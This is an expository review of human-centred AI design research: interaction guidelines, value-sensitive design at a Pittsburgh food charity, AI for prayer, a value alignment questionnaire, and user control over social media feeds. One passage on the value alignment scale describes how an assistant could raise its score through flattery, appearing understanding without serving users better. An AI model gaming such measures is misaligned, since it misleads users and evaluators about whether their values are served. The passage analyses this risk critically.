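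Shneiderman admits that researchers still need objective measures of both scales. He also leaves two problems open: people lose skills they may need when automation fails, and they stop paying attention when they rarely have to act. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates his framework with two opposite failures, excessive automation and excessive human control. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers were so sure of an automatic system that the manual didn't mention it. His example of excessive human control is cars that a drunk driver can start.

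### Criticisms, and revisions for agents

One criticism of the guidelines is that they cover a system's interface but not its outcomes. Amershi and colleagues deliberately kept only rules that a designer could check by looking at the interface. They left out Horvitz's principle of weighing costs, benefits and uncertainty before acting, because that happens inside the model. They also concede that a system could follow the rules on norms and biases and still seriously affect people's livelihoods. In the guidelines' defence, this limit makes them easy to apply, since a designer can check for a dismiss button in a minute but has no way to check for a rule like "build trust". Other methods can go beyond the interface. Chen, Schnabel and colleagues (2022), in *HINT*, proposed testing AI features with people before release, much as programmers test whether the parts of a program work together.

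Another complaint is that practitioners use guidelines selectively. The best evidence on how they use them concerns Google's People + AI Guidebook rather than Microsoft's list. In *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners used the guidebook to address design problems, but also to educate themselves and others, communicate with other teams and develop internal resources. They wanted more help earlier, with finding ideas and formulating the problem, to avoid creating products that fail. Microsoft's guidelines don't offer that help either, since they all apply to features a team has already decided to build.

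Applying only some of the guidelines isn't necessarily misuse. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page, which still presents the same eighteen rules, tells teams to decide which ones to prioritise. For example, a rule about when to interrupt users matters little for a search engine that never interrupts them. But a company might skip the rules that cost it money. The rule to explain why the system did something was among those that products broke most often, and Amershi and colleagues note that companies may have business reasons not to explain.

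The most important criticism in 2026 is that the rules suit single predictions better than agents. Most of the features in the 2019 test produced one thing at a time, such as a route, a song or a suggested word, and the user could ignore it. An agent may take thirty steps before anyone looks, and a mistake in the third can spoil the rest. The rule about scoping services when in doubt offers little protection, because it applies only when the system is uncertain what the user wants. An agent that is confident but wrong would make a purchase as readily as it would open a calendar. Horvitz's threshold, a principle the team left out, would treat the two differently.

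Later writers have tried to fill the gap. syntaxstream's newsletter post *39 Principles for Designing Human–AI Interaction* combines Microsoft's rules with Google's guidebook and IBM's six principles for generative AI, and adds that designers should limit what a system does by itself where the stakes require it. Cohoon (2026), a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, applies usability rules from 1990 to each stage of an agent's work. While the user plans a task, the system should help them write the request and should ask about missing details. While the agent works, the user needs a stop button and a way back to earlier versions. Afterwards, they need the result in a form that is easy to judge, such as a plot of an analysis or a summary with quotes and links.

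Cohoon's interviews also show that steering can wear people out. One person, tired of revising requests and checking the results, said, "maybe I'd just rather do it myself directly". More opportunities to intervene could make this worse if each one takes effort.

Bhatt and Mayer (2026), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction*, face the same trade-off. They consider systems that interpret speech, gestures and gaze. When a designer says "resize" while pointing at a button, the system proposes enlarging it and shows which signals it relied on, and the designer can accept, change or reject the proposal. The system then uses corrections to infer what the person prefers. They haven't built or tested such a system. They say the design puts transparency ahead of efficiency, which makes it a poor fit for frequent, minor actions where people prefer speed.

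## Designing from people's values: a food charity's algorithm and AI for prayer

Microsoft's rules about norms and bias led one tester to ask who defines what is unfair. Value-sensitive design is a method for answering that question from the start of a project. Designers identify the people a system will affect, find out what those people consider important, and use the answers to guide technical choices. Batya Friedman, a researcher at the University of Washington, introduced the method in the 1990s.

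In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe three kinds of investigation that designers repeat throughout a project. In the conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the system affects, which values are at stake and where those values might conflict. In the empirical investigation, they check these ideas against people's experience with technology. In the technical investigation, they study how a design can support the values they found. Designers of a scheduling assistant might guess that bookings affect family life, then ask parents what they do before work, and then let users protect time for commitments that aren't in their work calendar.

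Direct stakeholders use the system, and indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. When the assistant books your eight o'clock meeting, you are a direct stakeholder, and your colleague and your daughter are indirect ones. A designer who interviewed only users wouldn't hear about your daughter unless you mentioned her. According to *About VSD*, a page on the method's website, designers should also distinguish their own values from the stakeholders' values and from those the technology explicitly supports.

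### A trade-off at a food charity

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects food that shops can't sell and gets it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. A staff dispatcher chooses which organisation receives each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. Dispatchers each handled more than 100 donations on a busy day, and they tended to pick organisations they remembered from recent deliveries. As a result, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

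The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce this workload and spread the food more fairly, but somebody had to decide what "fairly" meant. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the food would tend to stay there.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had the people involved make that decision. They drew on participatory design, an older tradition in which the people a technology affects help design it. Lee and colleagues wanted participants to set the trade-offs directly, whereas in an earlier proposal for value-sensitive algorithms, designers had interpreted stakeholders' opinions and made the trade-offs.

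Lee and colleagues worked with 23 participants over a year: three members of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. The algorithm could consider eight factors, such as travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood and the number of weeks since the recipient last received a donation. They chose these from the factors stakeholders had mentioned in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, an earlier study of the same charity by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo. They left out each recipient organisation's type and address because participants might have used these to guess its clients' race, gender or age.

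### From choices to a model of each person

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. One might serve a poor neighbourhood 40 minutes away and the other a better-off neighbourhood ten minutes away.

From these answers, a program estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor. The resulting model scores a recipient by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding up the results:

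score = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + …

People aren't perfectly consistent, so the method adds random noise to each score. In the model, the bigger the gap between two recipients' scores, the more likely the person is to pick the one with the higher score. The program adjusts the weights until the model fits the person's answers as closely as possible.

Suppose a volunteer's weights are 3 for poverty and −2 for travel time, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A poor, distant recipient (poverty 0.8, travel 0.7) scores 2.4 − 1.4 = 1.0, and a better-off, nearby one (0.2 and 0.2) scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the food goes to the poorer neighbourhood. With weights of 2 and −3, the scores are −0.5 and −0.2, and the food goes to the nearby recipient instead.

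Fifteen participants also wrote their own rules, giving points to each factor. They then compared their rules with the model that the program had learned from their choices, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better represented their thinking. Ten chose the learned model, and five chose their own rules. The director of a shelter and food pantry preferred his rules, even though the learned model predicted 90% of his answers to new questions and his rules predicted 76%. He thought a policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

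One staff member's two models had different priorities. The model learned from her choices between recipients favoured short trips, because she was thinking about the day's logistics when she chose. The model built from rules she wrote favoured poor neighbourhoods. She picked the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most to her in practice, although the rule-based model appealed to her as a way to push herself. It is hard to say which model reflected her real values. Letting her decide seems fairest, but many participants had built the learned model last, so it may simply have matched what they were thinking that day.

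### A vote among the models

When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the eligible recipients, and a voting rule called the Borda count combines the rankings. The option in position k out of m gets m − k points. With three options, first place is worth two points, second place one and third place none. Here is a made-up example with three voters.

| Voter | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
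|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member | Nearby shelter | After-school club | Distant pantry |
| Recipient organisation | Distant pantry | After-school club | Nearby shelter |
| Volunteer | Distant pantry | Nearby shelter | After-school club |

The pantry gets 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 points, the shelter 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 and the club 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the food goes to the pantry.

However, all but one of the charity's stakeholders thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. On average they gave 46% of the vote to the staff, who run the operation, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. If the three voters in the example are given their groups' weights, the shelter gets (46 × 2) + (19 × 1) = 111 points, the pantry (24 × 2) + (19 × 2) = 86 and the club 46 + 24 = 70. The food now goes to the shelter, even though the voters' preferences are the same.

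Members of each group shared its votes equally. Three staff members shared 46 votes and eight recipient organisations shared 24, so one staff member's ranking counted about five times as much as one recipient organisation's.

The dispatcher sees the twelve highest-scoring organisations and makes the final choice. For each one, the screen shows the score as a share of the maximum, the factors on which the organisation stands out and the average rank each group gave it. Participants liked having a person decide. One staff member said a computer would never know that someone at a particular place "loves peaches". Seven participants also wanted to see each group's first choice, because the top twelve often included none of these choices. The Borda count rewards options that many voters rank fairly high, so a group's favourite can lose to a compromise.

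### What changed for recipients and participants

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
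| Median poverty rate in the recipients' neighbourhoods | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm was able to do better on both sides of the trade-off because dispatchers working from memory had missed recipients that were both needier and closer. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from participation. Choosing recipients at random was more equal still, with a Gini index of 32, so almost any program that considered every recipient would have spread the food more widely than the dispatchers did. The participants' values show more clearly in the shift towards poorer neighbourhoods, which random choice would not have produced. Lee and colleagues didn't test an algorithm that engineers or the charity's managers had written by themselves, so we don't know whether one would have done as well. They also ran their test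 on past data, so recipients couldn't turn down deliveries and volunteers couldn't refuse drives.

Participants' views changed too. All of them said that including several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy, and eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had found the choices hard. The staff discovered that some of them favoured large organisations and others mid-sized ones. The staff had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but several didn't. These results are encouraging, but the participants had chosen to take part, and one donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers.

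One volunteer saw that the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors that mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped build it, but she trusted the charity less. Showing people one another's values can reveal a disagreement that a vote doesn't resolve.

### Praying with AI

Nobody at the food charity objected to a computer doing the matching. Everyone wanted the food to reach people, and the dispatchers had too much work. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (Kwon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studies prayer, which people value for different reasons.

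Eight Korean Christians in their twenties, seven of them Protestant and one Catholic, kept diaries of their prayers for two weeks and gave interviews before and after. From these, Kwon and colleagues identified four values:

- **Self-reflection.** People went over their day and looked for ways to improve. One teacher prayed to recognise her shortcomings in the classroom.
- **Serenity.** They felt relief at telling God their worries, whether or not anything changed.
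- **Community.** Praying together encouraged some people, but others held back when somebody was watching.
- **Authenticity.** They wanted to be honest and to feel a direct connection with God. One woman disliked a service that had used lasers and drones to draw Jesus in the sky.

Kwon and colleagues then sketched four AI services and showed them to 21 Korean Christians, five of whom had kept diaries. None of the services existed, so the participants reacted to short descriptions and storyboards.

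| Service | What it would do | Willing to use it (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Thankful | Search the user's messages, photos and posts for things to be thankful for | 14 |
| Prayer of the Past | Print an old entry from the user's prayer journal at an unexpected moment | 13 |
| Prayer of the Other | Show other people's prayers on similar themes, without names | 12 |
| Question for Your Prayer | Ask questions about a prayer that had felt shallow | 9 |

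Participants were fairly comfortable leaving the tasks around prayer to technology. They already used it to find Bible verses and join services from home, and some liked the idea of an AI that suggested verses for their situation. One wanted to dictate journal entries instead of typing them, though another thought the writing itself would do her good.

Participants were much less willing to let AI do the praying. One man had asked ChatGPT for a prayer and got a finished text about his situation, which left him nothing to think through. He preferred a Bible app that asked him what he thought about a verse, even though it took more effort. Discussing Daily Thankful, a woman said she was uncomfortable letting AI look back over the day for her, because doing that was the purpose of a prayer of thanks. Another worried that talking to an AI would turn prayer into asking someone other than God for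 advice.

Efficiency is the wrong goal here because the effort is part of what people want. When Pattie Maes said she wouldn't want to repair her own car engine, she only cared about having a working car, which a mechanic could provide. But nobody can notice your blessings for you, because noticing them is the activity. Kwon and colleagues compare having it done for you to a virtual pilgrimage, which loses much of its meaning because the pilgrim makes no journey. In Horvitz's calculation, help that replaced the praying would have a negative benefit for someone who wants to pray, so even certainty about what the user wants would not justify acting.

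Participants' willingness to use the services complicates this argument. More people said they would use Daily Thankful than any other service, even though it took the most initiative and drew the clearest objection about replacing reflection. The service that asked questions, which Kwon and colleagues present as a better model for AI, came last. One participant said it would feel like an interview with "a very analytical person". The study had 21 participants and no working product, so another group could easily rank the services differently. But people may well use a convenient service that weakens something they value, and a company that measured only use would count that as success.

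Kwon and colleagues also suggest that a lack of explanation can help. The diarists often took chance events, such as a verse in a sermon, as answers to their prayers. Prayer of the Past would let people interpret an old entry in the same way by not explaining why it had appeared. But the choice would only look random, because the software would select entries to suit the person's recent concerns. Whoever controlled the selection could steer someone's prayers without their knowing it. One participant feared that small shifts in AI-generated content could have "cult-like influences" on prayer. A truly random choice would allow the same interpretations without that risk, though it could still bring up a painful memory.

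### Measuring whether people feel understood

Interviews like these take a long time, so researchers would like a quicker way to assess whether a system fits someone's values. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) offers a questionnaire, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale. Its opening example is an assistant that answers email while its owner, a teacher, is away. The assistant has information about the teacher's past decisions but not the values behind them. When a student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency, the assistant refuses because the teacher has refused such requests before, although the teacher would have granted this one.

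To build the scale, they collected 1,429 questions from earlier questionnaires, cut them to 274, and kept the 106 that seven experts judged most relevant. They report that they tested these on 607 users, 601 of whom completed the survey, and kept 518 after removing careless responses. Each person watched or read about one AI system, such as a household robot or a travel assistant, and rated the statements from 1 to 5. After a second survey, 13 statements remained, in two groups.

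Eight statements measure value understanding, meaning whether the system seems to grasp what matters to the user (for example, it "can put itself in my shoes"). The other five measure value manifestation, meaning whether its actions reflect what matters to the user. These five are all worded negatively (for example, "led me away from what I wanted"), so disagreeing with them raises the score. The overall score is the average of the two groups' scores.

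In a further test, 658 people saw either a good or a bad version of a system. The car either turned left carefully or took a risk, and the travel assistant planned a trip either to London in England or, by mistake, to London, Ontario. The better behaviour raised manifestation scores by 0.81 standard deviations for the car and 0.96 for the travel assistant. It raised understanding scores, which measured people's sense that the system understood them, by only 0.24 and 0.45.

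This scoring can reward flattery. An assistant could raise its understanding score by warmly repeating a user's concerns and saying it knows how much they matter, without doing anything better. If it scored 4.8 for understanding and 2.8 for manifestation, its average would be 3.8. A blunt assistant with scores of 3.0 and 4.4 would average 3.7, despite acting on the user's values far more reliably.

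The manifestation score gives some protection, but users can judge only what they notice. An assistant that always agreed with its user would also do well on a statement such as "prefers a different outcome than I do", even when the user was about to accept another evening meeting they would regret. Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers might one day train AI on the scale, but warn that a system trained this way might learn to appear understanding. They advise pairing the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression. For now, the scale is better suited to comparing designs than to training AI, and comparisons would ideally report both scores.

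The scale at least defines what it measures, unlike most of the papers in a review that Hegemann and colleagues cite. Of the 94 papers reviewed on aligning AI with human values, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a substitute for them.

### Does a list of values bias the answer?

Early value-sensitive design often began with values that researchers had named in advance. As Kwon and colleagues recount, Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues objected in 2009 that values depend on people's circumstances, and that designers should find out what people care about in their daily lives before applying predefined categories. In 2012 Alan Borning, who had helped develop the method, argued with Michael Muller that it should tone down its claims about universal values.

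In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) gave 18 designers a list of ten values, including autonomy, privacy, trust and efficiency. Each designer picked one, most often efficiency, and spent 20 minutes sketching an AI tool for designers with help from existing AI tools. Sixteen of the 18 struggled to turn their value into concrete features, and they found it easier to spot possible harms than to say what fulfilling the value would look like. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues think the AI tools pushed people towards efficiency. That may be partly true, but efficiency is an obvious goal for a work tool, and the study had no comparison group working without AI.

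In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers to record moments when an AI assistant's response didn't fit the situation, then work out in small groups what had been at stake. They didn't provide a list of values, so as not to influence the answers. One researcher had asked about movements against slavery and got mostly American examples. Another had asked how to protect distressed interviewees, and the assistant criticised the study for not including people in the middle of a crisis. The groups named general values such as transparency, and specific ones such as intellectual humility and the ability to replicate a study.

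None of the four prayer values is on the designers' list of ten, which supports Le Dantec's objection. But working without a list gives more power to whoever interprets the answers. Two researchers named the values in the prayer study, and they call one of them "self-improvement" in one part of their paper and "self-reflection" elsewhere. A list can also remind people of values they might overlook, such as the privacy of a friend whose messages Daily Thankful would read. And software needs fixed categories for some purposes, such as ranking social media posts by values that users choose. It seems best to ask open questions first and then use a list to check for gaps.

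People's values may also change while they work with a system. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, promote bidirectional human-AI alignment, in which AI adapts to people's values while people learn to question and correct it, and change along with it. Something like this happened at the food charity, where a volunteer who had been inconsistent about the size of organisations decided while writing the rules that size shouldn't matter. The designers who drifted towards efficiency may have adapted too, though in a way few would choose. Shen and colleagues leave open how to measure such changes, so it's hard to tell whether people have learned something or just given in to the system.

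### Who takes part, and what happens when they disagree

The food charity's algorithm most affects the people who eat the food, but none of them took part. *WeBuildAI* gives two reasons: clients usually don't know how the food reaches them, and the charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The reasons are understandable, but people can have a view on who needs food most without knowing about driving distances. Those who did take part had answered an email, and all but one were white. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more people from minorities and to find a way to include clients.

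People invited to take part in a design need to be able to change it. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, held six community meetings about a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the official documents and finds no record that officials considered or rejected a point that researchers had documented with affected families in 2019. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of repeated consultations that lead to nothing. WeBuildAI did better in this respect, because each participant's model had votes in every decision and the screen showed how each group had ranked the options.

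People may also decline to take part. *Power to the People?* (2022) counts abstaining as a form of participation, and some researchers in Arzberger and colleagues' workshops saw not using AI as a way to protect their values. Abstaining works for direct stakeholders, such as someone who prays without an app, but a food pantry's client can't opt out of an algorithm that sends the food somewhere else.

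When values conflict, it matters whether everyone has to accept the same result. Some Christians in the prayer study wanted to pray with others and some wanted to be alone, and an app could let each person choose. A donation can go to only one place, so the charity needed a common rule. Voting provides one, but it trades every value against the others. If a group believes that some recipients must never go without food for more than a month, it can only have its model rank them highly and hope that enough others agree. A firm limit applied before the vote would guarantee that those recipients get food in time, but the stakeholders would have to agree on the limit.

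### When a company writes the values

Most people who use AI assistants have no vote of this kind. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, the company organises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Within limits OpenAI sets, its models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that.

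In the terms of value-sensitive design, these are the designer's values, even though one of them is to serve the values of others. The company has good practical reasons to write them this way. WeBuildAI needed four or five sessions with each participant, over a year, to settle one kind of decision with eight factors, and a company can't repeat that for every subject people ask its models about. A published list also lets outsiders compare what the company promises with what its models do, which they couldn't do if the values existed only in training data. But the company decides what goes on the list and which value comes first, and a user who disagrees can change only what OpenAI's limits allow.

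The prayer study shows a weakness in relying on instructions. The man who asked ChatGPT for a prayer gave a clear instruction and got what he asked for, but only then realised he had wanted to do the thinking himself. OpenAI's value of human agency could lead a model to ask what was on his mind before writing anything. The model would first have to recognise that prayer, unlike most requests for text, is something a person may want help with but still want to do themselves.

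## Social media feeds: user controls and ranking by chosen values

Social media users, unlike chatbot users, rarely tell the software what they want. Platforms choose posts for them based mainly on what they have clicked, watched and shared before, and what people click on can differ a good deal from what they value.

### How a feed ranks posts

Most platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. A program estimates how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each post it could show. It multiplies each probability by a weight the platform has chosen, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes weighted sums like this as common in the industry.

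Suppose a platform gives a like one point and a comment five. Here are three made-up posts.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comedian's rant about a new rent law | 5% | 10% | 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 |
| A neighbour's appeal for a family after a fire | 20% | 3% | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 |
| A lawyer's explanation of the rent law | 10% | 2% | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |

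The rant comes first because people argue in the replies. It could come first even for a reader who has often said they want fewer arguments and more useful information.

Economists call what people choose their revealed preferences, and what they say they want their stated preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only their engagement, while the users' preferences are inconsistent. In this model, more engagement can mean happier or unhappier users, depending on how the content has changed. People might watch longer because the documentaries are better and they enjoy them, or because each clip in a run is just good enough to stop them leaving. The platform's data would show a similar rise in both cases. Some changes in the model can also raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit, so a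 platform might not discover its mistake until it had lost them.

Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, apply a similar distinction to generative AI, separating the long-term preferences people express from immediate desires they often regret. In two studies with a nationally representative sample of Americans who use generative AI, people mainly valued it for completing tasks, finding information and learning, and they reported benefits in the same areas. Social and emotional benefits were less common. People who felt more able to shape the AI's output reported greater gains in what they could do. Both measures were self-reported, so this link may partly reflect people who do well with AI coming to feel in control of it. Iyer and colleagues argue that designers should treat users' agency as a primary principle, including control over both the experience and its outcomes.

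Stated preferences can also mislead, because people may describe the person they would like to be. Someone can ask for history lectures and then never watch one. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, therefore proposes ranking by stated preferences as a complement to ranking by engagement, and finds that this could improve the quality of feeds and people's satisfaction with them.

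### Settings that did nothing

Platforms offer settings for adjusting a feed, but users can't easily tell whether the settings work. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, tested this with an experimental feed on which some settings worked and others changed the posts at random. People were more satisfied when the feed had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

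This experiment measured satisfaction, which is closer to felt control than to actual control. The researchers had decided in advance how much actual control people would have, and the random settings gave them none.

A team that included Vaccaro later repeated the test and got a much weaker result. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that shuffled them, some had a button that swapped the first two threads, and some had no setting. In 2018 the fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. This time the largest gap between any two groups was only about 0.13 points, and the results were compatible with no effect.

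Only 28% of the people with the fake slider used it. Using it raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. The working slider did not increase that feeling any more than the fake one did, so a person's sense of control was a poor guide to whether the slider worked. Follow-up tests with 123 Twitter users also found a small effect.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* supports the weaker result. In 17 experiments with 10,825 people, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it really improved their chances. These findings are also a reason to be cautious about the apparent benefit of the slider on the imitation Outlook inbox.

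### What YouTube's buttons changed

In 2022, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, measured how much control YouTube users actually have over their recommendations. For Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, 22,722 volunteers shared data about their YouTube use through a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. According to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or nothing for a comparison group. Deccan Herald's *YouTube's dislike button rarely shifts recommendations, researchers say* reports that the analysis covered more than 567 million recommendations.

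| Feedback sent to YouTube | Share of unwanted recommendations it prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

If a user would otherwise have received 100 unwanted videos, pressing "Not interested" would still have left 89 of them.

YouTube objected that Mozilla's method ignored how the controls work. The objection has some merit, because Mozilla counted similar videos as unwanted. "Don't recommend channel" could therefore block a channel completely and still score badly if other channels made similar videos. The objection is weaker for "Not interested", because someone who presses that button has already been shown the video and probably hopes to see fewer like it.

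Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people about how much control they felt they had. Many believed that the buttons changed nothing, though the buttons do have a small effect. Engadget reports that some participants watched videos while logged out, or through a service that hides their location, to avoid unwanted recommendations. People who volunteer for a project about regretted videos are probably unhappier with YouTube than most users, though this affects the survey more than the experiment. Still, people who have used a service for years have had far more opportunity to notice that a button does little than people who browse a feed for a minute. The 2018 study also found that existing controls on people's own social media had little effect on their satisfaction, and that many people simply scrolled quickly past what they didn't want.

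*How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2021) examined only how much control users felt they had. In a survey of 120 American users, autoplay and recommendations were the main features that lowered this feeling, while search and playlists raised it. In 13 design sessions, when users had a specific intention, they preferred interfaces that gave them more control. Someone who wants to learn how to fix a tap may resent suggestions that they would enjoy when browsing without a specific aim.

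Lukoff's dissertation, *Designing to Support Sense of Agency for Time Spent on Digital Interfaces*, describes an app built on this idea. SwitchTube lets people switch between a mode that starts with a search box and one that starts with recommendations. When 46 people used it, the search mode gave them a greater sense of agency without reducing the time they spent in the app. This suggests that a platform wouldn't necessarily lose viewing time by offering such a switch, though a larger trial would have to confirm the result.

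The largest platforms have mostly added limited controls. X lets people mute words, and both X and Instagram let them see posts in chronological order. Hsu and colleagues complain that platforms still rarely document exactly what a control does or give users an easy way to check it. Smaller networks have gone further. On Bluesky, users can subscribe to ranking algorithms that other people have written, or write their own with tools such as Skyfeed and Graze. On Mastodon, they can join a server whose rules they like. Replacing the whole ranking gives users much more control than sending feedback to the company's ranking.

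### Ranking by values, step by step

Most people won't write an algorithm, but they may be able to say they want more humour or less hostility. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed according to such requests. The person picks values from a library of 78 and gives each a weight from −1 (show me much less) to 1 (show me much more).

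The extension first collects about 70 posts from the feed that X has prepared. A language model then rates how strongly each post expresses each chosen value, from 0 (not at all) through 1 (weakly) to 2 (strongly). As in the food charity's model of each participant, the extension multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results, but here users set the weights themselves. It then sorts the posts by their totals. The process takes five to ten seconds and repeats as the user scrolls.

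Two users choose different weights for ranking the three posts from before. One cares most about knowledge and chooses weights of 1 for knowledge, 0.2 for humour and 0.5 for care. The other chooses 0.2 for knowledge, 0.5 for humour and 1 for care.

| Post | Knowledge | Humour | Care | First user's score | Second user's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedian's rant | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.4 | 0.2 + 1 + 0 = 1.2 |
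| Neighbour's appeal | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.0 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2.0 |
| Lawyer's explanation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2.0 | 0.4 + 0 + 0 = 0.4 |

The first user sees the explanation, then the rant, then the appeal, and the second sees them in reverse order. Neither sees the rant first, as they would if the posts were ranked by engagement.

The result depends on the model's ratings. If it gave the explanation 1 for knowledge instead of 2, the first user's score for that post would fall to 1.0 and the rant would rank first. Kolluri and colleagues compared the model with five human raters on 12 of the values. Its ratings differed from the human average by a mean of 0.45 points, while a single person's rating differed from the average of the other four by 0.61. The model is therefore about as reliable as one careful reader, but it could still misrank many posts.

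A weighted sum also can't represent every preference. A user might enjoy humour except when it mocks poor people, and a single weight for humour can't capture that exception.

Kolluri and colleagues started from 145 values in six published frameworks. They dropped any that a reader couldn't judge from a single post, and merged values that usually appeared together. One dropped value was "Control over your recommender", since no post can express it. This shows a limit of the whole approach, because sorting posts cannot by itself provide the kind of control Mozilla was looking for, which has to come from the sliders and from who owns them.

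### Can people tell that it worked?

Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried the extension, and many said it eased their frustration at having so little control. One participant noticed a lot of political content after their first attempt, worked out which values might be causing it, and saw a big difference after changing them. Ten of the 12 preferred the full library to a shorter list from a single framework, but they all tried the shorter list first, so practice may explain some of that preference.

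In a larger test, 257 people used either the full library or one of the shorter lists for ten minutes. Those with the full library used about half of its values. More than 60% of the values were each used by fewer than half of these people, which Kolluri and colleagues take as evidence that a large library serves varied tastes. But people may also have left values unused because ten minutes was too short to explore a long list.

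Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran a stricter test. They used 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory describes which values tend to go together and which tend to conflict, as caring for others does with personal achievement. They showed people two versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one ranked by values, and asked which was which. Random guessing would be right half the time.

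In the first study, 141 people compared feeds that each favoured one value they held strongly, and were right 76.1% of the time. In the second, 250 people set the weights with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one.

These users had actual control, since their weights determined the order of the posts. But many couldn't reliably see the effect when the ranking used several values. If a company's 19 sliders did nothing, users might not notice for some time, much as Vaccaro and colleagues' random settings went unnoticed. Designers could help by showing users, next to each post, which of their choices had moved it and how far.

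Designers can also ask people what they want without using sliders. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes a system that interviews the user until it has clear answers, then writes a short description of the feed they asked for. The model is instructed not to extrapolate beyond what the user has said. *Compass* (2026) instead draws on people's reflections while they use the feed. Conversation can capture conditions that a slider can't, such as wanting humour except when it's cruel, but it takes longer, and a model still has to interpret the answers.

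### An experiment on X during an election

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested how a different feed affects people, whereas the research discussed so far tested whether people could get the feed they wanted. They ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign.

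A language model flagged posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes that researchers consider harmful to democracy, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. For the first three days, nobody's feed changed. For the next seven, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added extra ones to others', while comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

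Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. But the first estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. They measured the effect the day after the experiment, so we don't know how long it lasts.

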